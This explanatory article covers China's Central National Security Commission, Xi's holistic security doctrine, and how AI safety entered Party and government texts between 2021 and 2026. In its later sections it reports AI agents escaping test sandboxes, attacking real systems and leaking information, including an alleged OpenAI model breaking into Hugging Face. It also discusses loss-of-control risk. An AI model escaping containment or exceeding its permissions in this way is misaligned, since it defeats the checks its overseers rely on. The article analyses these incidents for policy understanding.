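# China's Central National Security Commission and artificial intelligence

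## The commission and the holistic national security concept

The Central National Security Commission (中央国家安全委员会) is the Chinese Communist Party body that decides and coordinates national security policy. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, has chaired it since the Party set it up in 2013–2014. The commission is outside the government proper and publishes very little, but its doctrine, Xi's holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观, also translated as "overall" or "comprehensive"), is far better documented. Under this concept, security covers many linked fields, from the survival of the political system to food, data and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

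### Founding and place in the Party-state

The idea of such a commission is older than Xi's leadership. Jiang Zemin, who led the Party in the 1990s, took an interest in the American National Security Council during a visit to the United States in 1997, but the plan for a Chinese equivalent lapsed because of worries that it would give a single leader too much power. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China's agencies were slow to get the facts to the leadership. The Party responded in 2000 by creating a National Security Leading Small Group. In his testimony to an American congressional commission, *Transforming China's National Security Architecture in the Xi Era*, Joel Wuthnow (2022) described the group as weak because it met ad hoc and had no permanent staff.

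Xi's version originated at the 2013 Third Plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee, the Party's leading assembly of some two hundred voting members. (The 2024 Third Plenum, which called for AI safety oversight, is a different meeting.) The plenum introduced the commission in a passage on social governance, so many observers expected it to deal mostly with domestic affairs. The Politburo settled its basic structure on 24 January 2014, and Xi chaired the first meeting on 15 April. Zhao Chenxi's (2014) Chinese press report on the official case for the new body, *国家安全蓝皮书披露国安委设立背景及职能*, quoted Xi as saying that the country's security institutions could not yet meet its security needs.

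The Party's Central Committee delegates most decisions to the Politburo, which has about two dozen members, and the Politburo delegates the most important ones to its Standing Committee, which currently has seven. The State Council is the government's cabinet; the premier heads it and the ministries answer to it. According to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping to lead national security commission* (2014), the commission answers to the Politburo and its Standing Committee. It therefore ranks below the Party's top bodies and above the ministries, though its subordination to those bodies is largely formal because Xi leads the commission, the Politburo and the Standing Committee.

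The vice-chairs link the commission to the rest of the state. The Politburo first chose Li Keqiang, then premier, and Zhang Dejiang, then head of the legislature. Li Zhanshu replaced Zhang in 2018. The three vice-chairs since 2023 have been Li Qiang, the premier; Zhao Leji, who heads the legislature; and Cai Qi, who runs the Central Committee's General Office, which manages the top leaders' paperwork and schedules. Cai held a senior post in the commission's own office from 2014 to 2016, according to China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials' careers.

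That office is the commission's permanent staff. Wuthnow (Jamestown Foundation, 2021) placed it inside the General Office, with staff from civilian ministries and the military. Its head has always been the head of the General Office, first Li Zhanshu, then Ding Xuexiang and now Cai. Chinese media reported that Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security, was its deputy head. The Party has not described the office's daily work. Wuthnow guesses, based on the equivalent offices at lower levels, that such staff schedule meetings and control which papers reach which leaders.

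Other Party commissions also handle security. The Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission coordinates the police and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence ministry, while the Central Military Commission runs the armed forces. Wuthnow considered the unclear division of labour among these bodies one of the system's weaknesses.

### The local network

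From early 2019, Party committees in provinces, cities and counties set up their own security commissions. The local Party secretary chairs each one, and the governor or mayor is normally a vice-chair. Local newspapers often report their meetings, and Wuthnow used these reports to work out the order in which the commissions meet. The central commission meets first, then the provinces, then cities and counties, and each meeting helps set the agenda for the level below. Members study Xi's speeches, hear reports from departments and discuss what they consider local security matters, such as epidemics, government debt, supply chains or, in Yunnan, cross-border crime. The Wenzhou commission described its aim as keeping small troubles inside the village and big ones inside the township.

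The local commissions have little under their command. Local Party committees do not control troops, and since 2017 local leaders have needed central permission to mobilise the paramilitary police. Jiangxi province's 2020 plan for geological disasters gives the work to the emergency management office and leaves out the provincial security commission. Schwarck (2024), in *The Power Vertical*, found that changes begun in 2016–2017 removed local state security bureaus from the control of local Party committees and gave the ministry in Beijing power over their staff and budgets. So the local commissions look better suited to passing priorities down and information up than to running operations.

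In *China's New "Black Box"*, Wuthnow (2017) argued against the common view that the central commission would concentrate on domestic security, and expected it to play a major role in foreign affairs too. By 2021, the spread of local commissions down to the counties had changed his mind, and he thought the evidence favoured a body that mainly supervises domestic security.

### The legal basis

Two statutes give the commission tasks without naming it. Article 5 of the 2015 National Security Law provides for a "central national security leading body" (中央国家安全领导机构) that makes decisions on national security work, draws up the national security strategy, guides its implementation and coordinates major matters. Article 5 of the 2021 Data Security Law gives the same body parallel tasks for data and also tells it to set up a national coordination mechanism for data security. The Data Security Law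 is relevant to AI because developers train models on data.

It is safe to infer that the "leading body" is the commission, because the drafters of the 2015 law reused the Politburo's description of the commission's role almost word for word. In January 2014 the Politburo had charged it with "making overall plans and coordinating major issues and major work concerning national security".

Xi's holistic national security concept preceded the National Security Law. When Li Shishi, who headed the legislature's legal affairs commission, presented the draft law in December 2014, he justified it by citing Xi's new concept and told legislators that existing security laws fell far short of what the country now faced (Li 2015, *关于《中华人民共和国国家安全法（草案）》的说明*). In a Carnegie question-and-answer piece, the scholar Zhao Kejin (2015) judged that the finished law would probably strengthen the Central National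 Security Commission.

Much legislation followed. Chen Yixin, the current minister of state security, reviewed the doctrine's first ten years in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* (2024), he counted more than 20 laws devoted to national security and over 110 other laws and regulations with security clauses. He also credited two sets of internal Party rules, one on the Party's leadership of security work and one on the responsibilities of Party committees, with settling who leads and who carries out decisions. These rules may matter as much as the statutes to officials inside the system, since they bind the Party committees above them.

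### The doctrine and its list of fields

Xi introduced the concept at the commission's first meeting, where he told members that the Party "should make national security its top priority", in the official English text of *A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi, 2021). The core formula ranks kinds of security by function. In the English wording of Our China Story's *"A Holistic Approach to National Security" was proposed*, the people's security is the goal, political security the foundation and economic security the basis. Military, cultural and social security are the guarantee, and international security is the support.

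In practice, political security comes before the people's security. The government's May 2025 white paper, *新时代的中国国家安全* (State Council Information Office, 2025), has a section on putting political security first. It defines the core of political security as the security of the regime and the system, which means above all the Party's leadership and hold on power. In study material from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xi reconciles the two by treating the people's security as central and political security as its guarantee. This argument assumes that Party, people and state form a single community, in which case the two kinds of security do not conflict. If that assumption is wrong, the doctrine offers no way to weigh the people's safety against the Party's.

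The white paper instructs officials to plan security in every other field from the standpoint of political security and to stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. Under this approach, a bank failure, a contaminated vaccine or a faulty AI system is a possible threat to Party rule.

In 2014 Xi listed eleven security fields: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, scientific and technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. NTD, a broadcaster hostile to the Party, reproduced the full list a few days later in *【禁聞】國安會以政治為本 洩「黨國」機密* (2014). The 2025 white paper lists twenty fields. It replaces "information" with "network" and adds nine fields: finance, food, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, data and artificial intelligence.

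The white paper, dated 12 May 2025, contains the earliest firmly dated official list that includes AI. The twenty fields are probably older. They most likely come from the study outline of the doctrine that the Party issued for its officials in April 2022. The commission had already named AI, in one clause, at its May 2023 meeting.

The white paper says its list of twenty fields adjusts to social development, but denies that this amounts to treating everything as security. Guangming Daily's *加强新兴领域国家安全能力建设* (2026) quotes the Central Committee's proposal for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan, which names ten "emerging fields" where the country must build security capacity. AI is third, after networks and data. The last is low-altitude airspace, where drones fly, which is not on the white paper's list. Xinhua's *坚定不移贯彻总体国家安全观 以更高水平平安中国建设保障中国式现代化行稳致远* (2026) reports that Xi again told officials to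 follow the doctrine in a September 2026 instruction on public safety.

The word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate in these texts because it means both "safety" and "security". For example, the white paper's phrase 构建人工智能安全监管和评估体系 can be correctly translated as either "build a system for regulating and assessing AI safety" or "build a system for regulating and assessing AI security". The first suggests engineers testing whether a model behaves as intended, while the second suggests officials guarding the state against hackers, foreign powers or subversion. The context rarely shows which meaning is intended, because the white paper uses the same word for factory accidents and for the defence of the regime.

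### What the public record shows

Most of what outsiders know about the commission's meetings comes from readouts, the short official summaries that the state news agency Xinhua issues afterwards. Xinhua published one for the first meeting in each of the last three Central Committee terms, in April 2014, April 2018 and May 2023. Many meetings have no published readout. Wuthnow calculated from references in local coverage that the commission had held at least four full meetings between the Party congress of October 2017 and late 2021, only one of which the Party had publicised.

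Xinhua's summary, *习近平主持召开二十届中央国家安全委员会第一次会议强调 加快推进国家安全体系和能力现代化 以新安全格局保障新发展格局* (2023), is fairly typical of the genre. It names Xi and the three vice-chairs but not the standing members, ordinary members and heads of relevant departments who also attended. It gives the titles of two documents that the commission approved, one on a risk-monitoring and early-warning system and one on security education, and refers to the rest only as "other documents". It does not record who proposed what, any disagreement, or any instructions to a particular ministry.

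Readouts are better evidence of priorities than of decisions. Party editors choose the wording carefully, so a change between meetings is probably significant. China Daily's *习近平:全面贯彻落实总体国家安全观 开创新时代国家安全工作新局面* (2018), a report on the 2018 meeting, lists political security as the first task, followed by institutions, strategy, capacity, major risks, law and public awareness. The list does not include technology. Five years later, political security was still first, and the governance of networks, data and AI came directly after it.

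### Coordination or control

Scholars have disagreed from the beginning about the commission's purpose. David Lampton named both proposed purposes, policy coordination and political power, in the subtitle of one of the earliest studies.

Chinese strategists argued that ministries withheld information from each other and protected their own authority, and that only a body above them all could make them work together. *Preparing China's National Security Strategy for the New Era*, a strategy text translated by the Center for Strategic Translation, said the commission would "break down the barriers of departmental interests". The slow reporting after the Belgrade bombing was the sort of failure the strategists had in mind.

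Other scholars emphasise Xi's personal role. Cheung (2020), in *The Chinese National Security State Emerges from the Shadows to Center Stage*, described Xi as building a national security state under his direct control. Cheung traced this turn to Xi's worries about domestic stability and the Party's resilience rather than to any single shock. Appointments also suggest Xi's central role. Greitens (2023), in *New Leaders in "National" Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, reported that some holders of the key internal security posts were close to Xi.

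Wuthnow argues that the commission was meant to improve coordination, strengthen Xi's control, and transfer authority from the state to the Party. This seems right, and the first two motives are compatible. The old small group lacked the means to make ministries cooperate, and whatever coordination the new commission achieves probably depends on having Xi as chair and his chief aide running the office.

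The evidence is stronger for Xi's control than for better coordination, though. Outsiders can check who holds which post and where the office sits. Better coordination would show in how agencies handle a crisis or a contested decision, and the Party keeps those records closed. Chen wrote in 2024 that security work had moved "from fragmentation to centralization, from inefficiency to efficiency", but he runs one of the ministries involved.

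## How AI was written into China's national security texts

AI first appears in these texts in 2021, as the last item in a list of four. By 2025 it had its own clauses in the Party's and government's main statements on security. The commission issued only one of the texts, and the Politburo, the Central Committee and the government issued the others. The texts also differ in authority, since a Central Committee resolution binds Party members to a programme, while readouts and white papers only report or explain policy.

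### The 2021 strategy and the commission's 2023 meeting

On 18 November 2021 the Politburo reviewed a National Security Strategy for 2021–2025. The Party has not published the strategy, so the public evidence for its contents is the readout of the meeting. The Chinese readout mentions AI security (人工智能安全) once. The sentence begins with the coronavirus epidemic and then seeks better "governance capabilities" in biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI security (translation from the newsletter Neican, *Politburo meeting*, 2021). Political security gets several sentences on subversion, infiltration and ideology.

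Xinhua's short English version, *CPC leadership reviews documents on national security strategy, military honors regulations* (2021), omits the AI phrase and mentions only "other emerging areas", so people who relied on it would not have seen that AI had been added. The Chinese term translated as "emerging areas", 新型领域 (literally "new-type fields"), is close to 新兴领域 ("emerging fields"), the label under which later texts put AI.

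The readout does not identify the drafters, but the National Security Law almost certainly gives the commission the job of drawing up the strategy. The commission therefore probably prepared the document that the Politburo reviewed, and the AI phrase may have started with its staff.

The commission itself addressed AI at a meeting on 30 May 2023. Xinhua's Chinese summary of the meeting lists five tasks, and the second, directly after political security, is 提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平. The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), translates this as "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". The Chinese runs the words for "network", "data" and "artificial intelligence" together without punctuation, and the translator combined the first two into "internet data". "Networks, data and AI"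 is the better reading, because the 2021 readout and the 2025 white paper both treat networks and data as separate fields.

The commission had moved AI higher on its agenda since 2021, but there is little evidence that it had done more. The readout names two documents approved that day, and neither has AI in its title.

Five months later, in October 2023, Xi put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative, which stated China's position to other governments. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, traces the idea of a supervision system for AI safety to this initiative. If that is right, the idea appeared in a diplomatic text about nine months before the Central Committee adopted it as domestic policy.

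### The 2024 resolution

The 2024 Third Plenum met from 15 to 18 July and adopted a resolution on reform. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* describes it as a 50-page document with 300 measures to complete by 2029. AI appears in three quite different contexts in the resolution.

The chapter on economic development lists AI as one of eight "strategic industries", which also include aerospace, biomedicine and quantum technology. The Party promises to improve the policy and governance systems that promote these industries.

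One sentence in the chapter on culture calls for China to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" (完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制). It belongs to an item on governing the internet, next to commitments on online content, public opinion and the protection of minors, so the concern here is what AI systems publish.

The clause on AI safety oversight, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, is in chapter XIII, on modernising the national security system. The official English text, the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Translations of *anquan* (安全) vary. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported an "AI security supervision system", while the China Media Project wrote of AI "safety".

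The surrounding text gives some help with the meaning. The chapter has four items:

- **Item 50** is about the security system itself: coordination, law, strategy and early warning.
- **Item 51** is about "public security governance" and contains the AI clause.
- **Item 52** is about social governance, including neighbourhood disputes, public complaints and organised crime.
- **Item 53** is about foreign-related security, including sanctions and Chinese interests overseas.

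Item 51 covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety before it reaches AI. Most of these involve unintended harm to the public, which favours "safety" as the translation. But the sentence on AI oversight also provides for a stronger cybersecurity system, and cybersecurity is largely about hostile acts. "Safety" seems the better translation on balance, though the drafters may well have meant both safety and security.

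The Party also published a study guide to the resolution for its officials, compiled by publishing houses under its propaganda and organisation departments. The Washington think tank CSIS translated excerpts as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Question 97 is about why China needs this oversight system. (The translators rendered the same Chinese words as "AI safety" in the question and "AI security" in the first line of the answer.) The answer gives three reasons. The first is that AI is developing fast and may do harm that regulators should anticipate. The second is that high-quality growth requires China to avoid the old mistake of developing first and governing later. The third is that China wants to take part in, and lead, the global governance of AI. The guide cites American standards, European Union rules and Britain's AI summit as evidence that other governments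 are already active.

The same answer calls AI security an important part of the holistic national security concept, which links AI to the doctrine more strongly than the resolution's clause does by itself. Yet the guide's answer to question 95, on the national security system, lists sixteen security fields and omits AI, data, finance and food. The list ends with "and others" (等), so the two answers do not strictly conflict. The most likely explanation is that the answer to question 95 reused an older list. AI's place among the fields was therefore not yet fixed in the Party's standard wording in 2024.

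### What the position of a clause can show

The resolution puts AI oversight in its security chapter, which is evidence that the drafters classified it as a security problem. They could have put it in the chapter on the economy, which contains the commitment to regulate data security, or the chapter on innovation, which contains the commitment to monitor risks to science and technology security. Its placement in the security chapter gives officials good grounds for treating AI oversight as national security work.

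The clause's position is a much weaker guide to who will carry it out. The Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, and the translator added the "we will" in the English version. Item 51 covers work that falls to several agencies, including the authorities for emergency management, drugs and public health, so it does not show which one is responsible. The study guide's answer on AI does not name an agency either.

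In September 2024, TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released an AI Safety Governance Framework. The China Media Project presented the framework as a first indication of what the promised oversight system might look like. The same committee had earlier written standards for removing politically sensitive material from the training data of generative models, a subject closer to the resolution's culture chapter. Its work therefore covered matters that the resolution had put in two separate chapters. The framework is not binding law, though, and its release does not prove that the Party made the regulator responsible for the whole clause.

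The terms listed next to AI may be a better clue to how the drafters classify it than the chapter heading. The 2021 readout puts AI directly after cybersecurity and data security. The commission's 2023 list groups it with networks and data, the 2024 resolution pairs it with cybersecurity, and the 2025 white paper groups it with networks and data again. This pattern suggests that the drafters see AI security as an extension of information security, which is the internet regulator's responsibility. It is only a clue, because texts of this kind reuse each other's phrases and drafters can keep a grouping out of habit.

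### The texts of 2025 and 2026

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions an outside expert lectures and Xi then speaks. According to a translator's note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the only earlier session on AI was in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the 2025 lecture. The official topic was strengthening both the development and the supervision of AI, but most of the readout is about development. Xi spoke at length about advanced chips, basic software, data, computing infrastructure, finance and talent.

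One paragraph deals with risk. Xi called for laws, policies, application norms and ethical standards, and for a system of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系). The aim was to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), a formula Xi had used at the 2018 session. The monitoring and response system was the more substantial addition. In 2023 the commission had approved a general early-warning system for national security risks, and Xi was now asking for something similar for a single technology.

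The Chinese text of the April readout, which CSIS published beside its translation, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, does not contain the phrase "national security" (国家安全). In 2018 Xi had explicitly tied the same formula to protecting national security. The Politburo was probably treating AI as technology policy that day, with safety as one part of it. The omission does not indicate a retreat, because the government's white paper on national security, published seventeen days later, made AI one of the doctrine's fields.

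The white paper's passage on emerging fields is headed 筑牢网络、数据、人工智能安全屏障, officially translated as "Fortifying cybersecurity, data security, and AI safety and security". For AI, the translators rendered *anquan* as "safety and security", where the 2024 resolution had used only "safety". The passage also describes a system that adds assessment to the supervision the resolution called for.

The English version of the white paper says China "has established" this system. The Chinese verb has no tense and could equally describe work in progress. Ten months earlier, the Central Committee had only promised to set up oversight, so the English wording is weak evidence that a finished system existed by May 2025.

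The 2021 security strategy ran to the end of 2025. On 23 October 2025, the Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026–2030, and published it in English as *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025). As in the 2024 resolution, AI appears under both growth and security. The passage on digital technology promotes AI across industry, culture, welfare and social governance. It then turns to control with the words "Strengthen AI governance" (加强人工智能治理), in the unofficial translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs, *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. The laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines it goes on to list are nearly the same as those in Xi's April list. The passage does not mention the monitoring and emergency response system.

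The proposal's security passage includes AI among the emerging fields and uses the phrase "national security capacity" (国家安全能力建设). Earlier texts had mostly called for governing AI. The new phrase is broader, because the state can build capacity by acquiring tools and expertise as well as by writing rules.

Xi then took the proposal to the officials responsible for carrying it out. On 20 January 2026 he opened a study session for provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The session was meant for studying the October plenum and making a good start on the new plan, according to *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. Such sessions are one way a line in a Party document becomes required study for the people who run ministries. Xi's speech, which *Qiushi* printed in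 April, began with the political value of five-year plans, fourteen of which China had already carried out. The legislature adopted the new plan in March 2026, making it state policy as well as Party policy.

| Date | Text | Issuing body | Phrase on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2021 | Readout on the National Security Strategy for 2021–2025 | Politburo | 人工智能安全, "artificial intelligence security" |
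| 30 May 2023 | Meeting readout | Central National Security Commission | 提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平, "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence" |
| 18 July 2024 | Third Plenum resolution | Central Committee | 建立人工智能安全监管制度, "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| 25 April 2025 | Study session readout | Politburo | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI |
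| 12 May 2025 | White paper on national security | State Council Information Office | 构建人工智能安全监管和评估体系, "a regulatory and assessment system for AI safety and security" |
| 23 October 2025 | Proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan | Central Committee | 加强人工智能治理, "Strengthen AI governance" |

### Development alongside security

All of these texts pair security with development. In 2021 the Politburo wanted a "dynamic balance" between the two, and in 2023 the commission wanted their "deep integration". The security chapter of the 2024 resolution opens with a call for development and security to reinforce each other. The April 2025 session paired the development of AI with its supervision, and the white paper bases AI oversight on giving development and security equal weight (发展与安全并重). The plan proposal covers the promotion of AI and its governance in adjacent sentences.

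The pairing does not settle what an official should do when the two aims conflict, for example when a safety test would delay a model that industry wants. The study guide comes closest to a rule by rejecting growth that sacrifices safety and recommending developing and governing at the same time (边发展、边治理). That rules out leaving regulation until later, but the guide does not say how much delay or cost is acceptable.

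The white paper also counts slow development as a danger in its own right. Its Chinese text includes the sentence 不发展是最大的不安全, literally "not developing is the greatest insecurity", which the official English version renders more mildly as "stagnation leads to insecurity". On this view, falling behind in AI is itself a security failure. Government bodies can therefore cite national security as a reason either to hold back a risky system or to release it sooner.

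## Which dangers the texts mean by AI safety and security

The Party's main texts call for AI safety in a clause or two and name few of the dangers. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a much fuller official list in a signed article published on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, called the article one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about AI.

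In his opening paragraph, which the Chinese news outlet Caixin reprinted, Chen tells readers to follow the holistic national security concept and to speed up work on a system for preventing and controlling AI security risks. He then goes through Xi's guidance on AI, which treats AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement", in Cowhig's (2026) translation. The article has no legal force, and its list of AI dangers presumably reflects Chen's job as head of a counter-intelligence service.

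### Chen's six risks

Political security comes first in Chen's list, which says that AI products had more than 500 million users in China by June 2026 and handled over 140 trillion tokens a day (the fragments of words that models read and write). "Hostile forces" can use deepfakes, generated text and images, and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Chen calls this public-opinion warfare and cognitive warfare, and he sees it as a direct threat to the political system and the official ideology. The new element is the lower cost, since a propagandist no longer has to pay people to write the rumours. The usage figures are only loosely related to this threat, because they measure how widely AI is used in China, while the danger he describes comes from opponents who could use any model.

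Chen's second risk is hacking. He cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI now speeds up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of malware. He writes that some states and organisations can find flaws in bulk, link them automatically into a path of attack and carry out complex intrusions. Attacks therefore take less skill and money, which endangers China's critical information infrastructure.

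Anthropic had announced Mythos on 7 April and withheld it from general users. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reported that the model had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in the media library FFmpeg. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that Chen gives no example of an attack. Chen also does not allege that anyone has used either model against China. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) noted that he does not discuss China's own offensive hacking.

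The third risk is espionage and data leaks. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to crawl websites, mine data and build profiles of people. Chinese users also send sensitive material abroad when they enter it into foreign AI products. Chen also mentions "lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became hugely popular in early 2026. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a user's computer. Chen warns that outsiders could take over the device permissions that such tools hold.

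The fourth danger is foreign technology controls. Chen accuses "relevant countries" of invoking national security to blacklist companies, restrict exports, monopolise standards and build closed-source ecosystems. The harm is that China and other countries get too little AI. That is a security problem only if slow development is itself a danger, and the 2025 white paper holds that it is.

The fifth risk is to social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned training data may amplify prejudice, misuse of personal information may destroy users' trust, and automated decisions make it hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake. Chen adds that AI has developed faster than laws and ethical rules, so regulators often act too late.

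Chen discusses war last. He writes that whoever can use algorithms to see in finer detail, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he says AI helped to combine intelligence, identify targets and support decisions. He says AI is moving from a supporting role in war to a key one.

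Five of the six risks come mainly from an opponent or a foreign rival. The exception, the fifth, is mainly about how the technology itself behaves and how China governs it. Loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot direct or stop, is not among the six. The omission is striking because Mythos, one of the two models Chen names, had escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet, according to ChinaTalk. Chen cites Mythos only as an example of what human attackers can now do.

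### The remedies

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants closer coordination between government departments and stronger security reviews. He also proposes a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, similar to the monitoring and response system that Xi requested in April 2025. He wants lawmakers to move faster on AI-specific rules covering research, development, application and oversight.

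Chen also recommends more research into AI's basic principles and key technologies, including chips and software. This is industrial policy, but it follows from his fourth risk, because a country that makes its own chips is less vulnerable to export controls. He proposes open rules and shared technology internationally. None of the measures in China Daily's summary would limit how capable a model may become.

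### The internet regulator's lists

Twelve days before Chen's article, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the cybersecurity coordination bureau at the Cyberspace Administration, listed five "security risks and challenges" at a press conference. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) carried the state broadcaster's account. Wang's and Chen's lists overlap a good deal, but they begin with different dangers, and each includes some that the other omits.

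| Danger | Place in Chen's list | Place in Wang's list |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours and harmful content | First | Fourth |
| Automated hacking | Second | Second |
| Espionage and data leaks | Third | Third, through hijacked agents |
| Foreign technology controls | Fourth | Fifth |
| Opaque or biased models | Fifth | First |
| AI in warfare | Sixth | Absent |
| Loss of control | Absent | Second |
| Risky biological and genetic research | Absent | Fourth |
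| Falling demand for labour | Absent | Fourth |

Wang began with an engineering problem. Deep-learning systems are hard to interpret, and a tiny change in the input can produce a wrong answer, so organisations cannot safely use them widely where errors have serious consequences. *Anquan* here clearly means "safety". In the last item, which was closer to Chen's concerns, Wang accused unnamed countries of publishing false test reports to discredit other countries' models, and of using their advantage in training data to spread their values.

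Wang's second item covers both hacking and loss of control. Wang said that several large technology companies had recently disclosed incidents in which models escaped control during safety evaluations. Agents had got out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments used for testing, and attacked real systems. Wang called for high vigilance against "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险). The danger Wang described with this strong term is a kind of network intrusion carried out by an AI agent, which fits the habit in Party texts of grouping AI with networks and data.

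The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 first issued in 2024, has given loss of control more weight with each version. The 2024 version listed it last among the ethical risks, as a future possibility that AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. It also introduced a scheme for grading AI risks, which regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt, according to an October 2025 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The Cyberspace Administration released a further version on 14 September 2026, the day after Chen's article. Martin reported that this version concentrates on autonomous agents and on robots and other embodied AI, and identifies loss of control as a core risk.

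The later versions, like the first, are not binding. The Carnegie commentary described the framework as a guide to what China's AI policy community thinks and a possible preview of technical standards. On that view, the framework is good evidence that Chinese specialists take loss of control seriously, but weaker evidence that the leadership would make sacrifices to prevent it.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

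Xi had spoken about human control two months before Chen wrote. On 17 July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with four proposals on global governance, including one to strengthen awareness of risk. Xinhua quoted him as calling for AI to remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) and for timely improvements to the measures that prevent loss of control. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He also repeated his earlier call for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, this time before a foreign audience.

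In the same speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "stretching the concept of national security" (泛化国家安全概念) in AI and placing their own security above that of others. This complaint is in tension with his own national security doctrine, which keeps adding fields, including AI. A month before the speech, a People's Daily essay (2026), *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, said that AI was deeply reshaping the boundaries of national security.

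The white paper denies that a longer list means treating everything as security, and Xinhua's commentary on the speech also offers an official answer of sorts. The commentary links Xi's objection to technical barriers and the politicisation of scientific cooperation, which widen the gap between rich and poor countries. By this reasoning, a state may define its own security broadly at home but should not cite security to deny technology to others.

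The distinction is real and covers most of what Xi objects to in American export controls, but it is less helpful for judging domestic measures that affect foreigners. Chen's third risk is leaks through the use of foreign AI products. Banning those products would be a security measure, but it would also shut out foreign companies. Neither the white paper nor the commentary offers a test for when such a measure goes too far.

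### Party rule or catastrophic risk

Outside observers disagree about how to read these texts. Some think "AI safety" in them mostly means the safety of Party rule. Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), which introduces a French translation of Chen's article, argues that the Party worries most about what AI could do to its control of politics. Bloomberg's report similarly describes Chen as seeing risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

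The best textual evidence for this reading is Chen's list of six risks, because of its first item and its omissions. Chen wrote after Xi had called for human control and Wang had warned of extreme loss of control, but his list includes neither subject. The doctrine's ranking of political security above every other kind also supports this reading.

Other observers think China's concern about catastrophe is real and growing. In a June paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI (the most advanced models). The paper's main example was the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

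The texts of 2026 support this second reading better than anything available to Carnegie at the time. Besides Wang's warning and the new framework, they include a remark by Xi at a Politburo study session early in the year, where he told officials to prepare for "technology out of control" (技术失控), ethical failures and the abuse of data. The review *智启新潮护安澜* (2026) in *China Cyberspace*, which also published Chen's article, quotes the remark and describes two episodes at OpenAI. In July, according to the review, an internal OpenAI model that had escaped control broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August OpenAI slowed some work on its Astra model because internal tests suggested that it might have reached the company's "critical" safety threshold.

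Each side has a reasonable reply to the other. Those who believe the concern is real can point out that political security comes first in almost every text written under the doctrine, so Chen had little choice about where to put it in his list. His ministry also hunts spies, so it is unsurprising that he sees hostile people behind most dangers. Sceptics can answer that the alarming incidents in official texts are conveniently American. In the journal's account of the Hugging Face break-in, rigid safety rules stopped closed American models from helping, and an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu resolved the crisis. A reader could take this as an advertisement for Chinese AI as easily as a warning about loss of control.

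The evidence supports a position between the two. Concern about loss of control has clearly risen in the regulator's texts and in Xi's statements, and dismissing all of it as cover for censorship would be a mistake. But "catastrophic" may be too strong a word for most of it. Apart from the 2024 framework's brief speculation about AI competing with humans for control, the incidents and warnings are about agents breaking into computer systems.

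Brian Tse, head of the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, gave a similar account in AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). He said Chinese policy concentrates on present-day harms and treats AI much like electricity or the car, as a useful technology that regulation can manage. He added that the government had made AI a higher priority because of jumps in capability, "warning shots" from well-known incidents and the automation of AI development.

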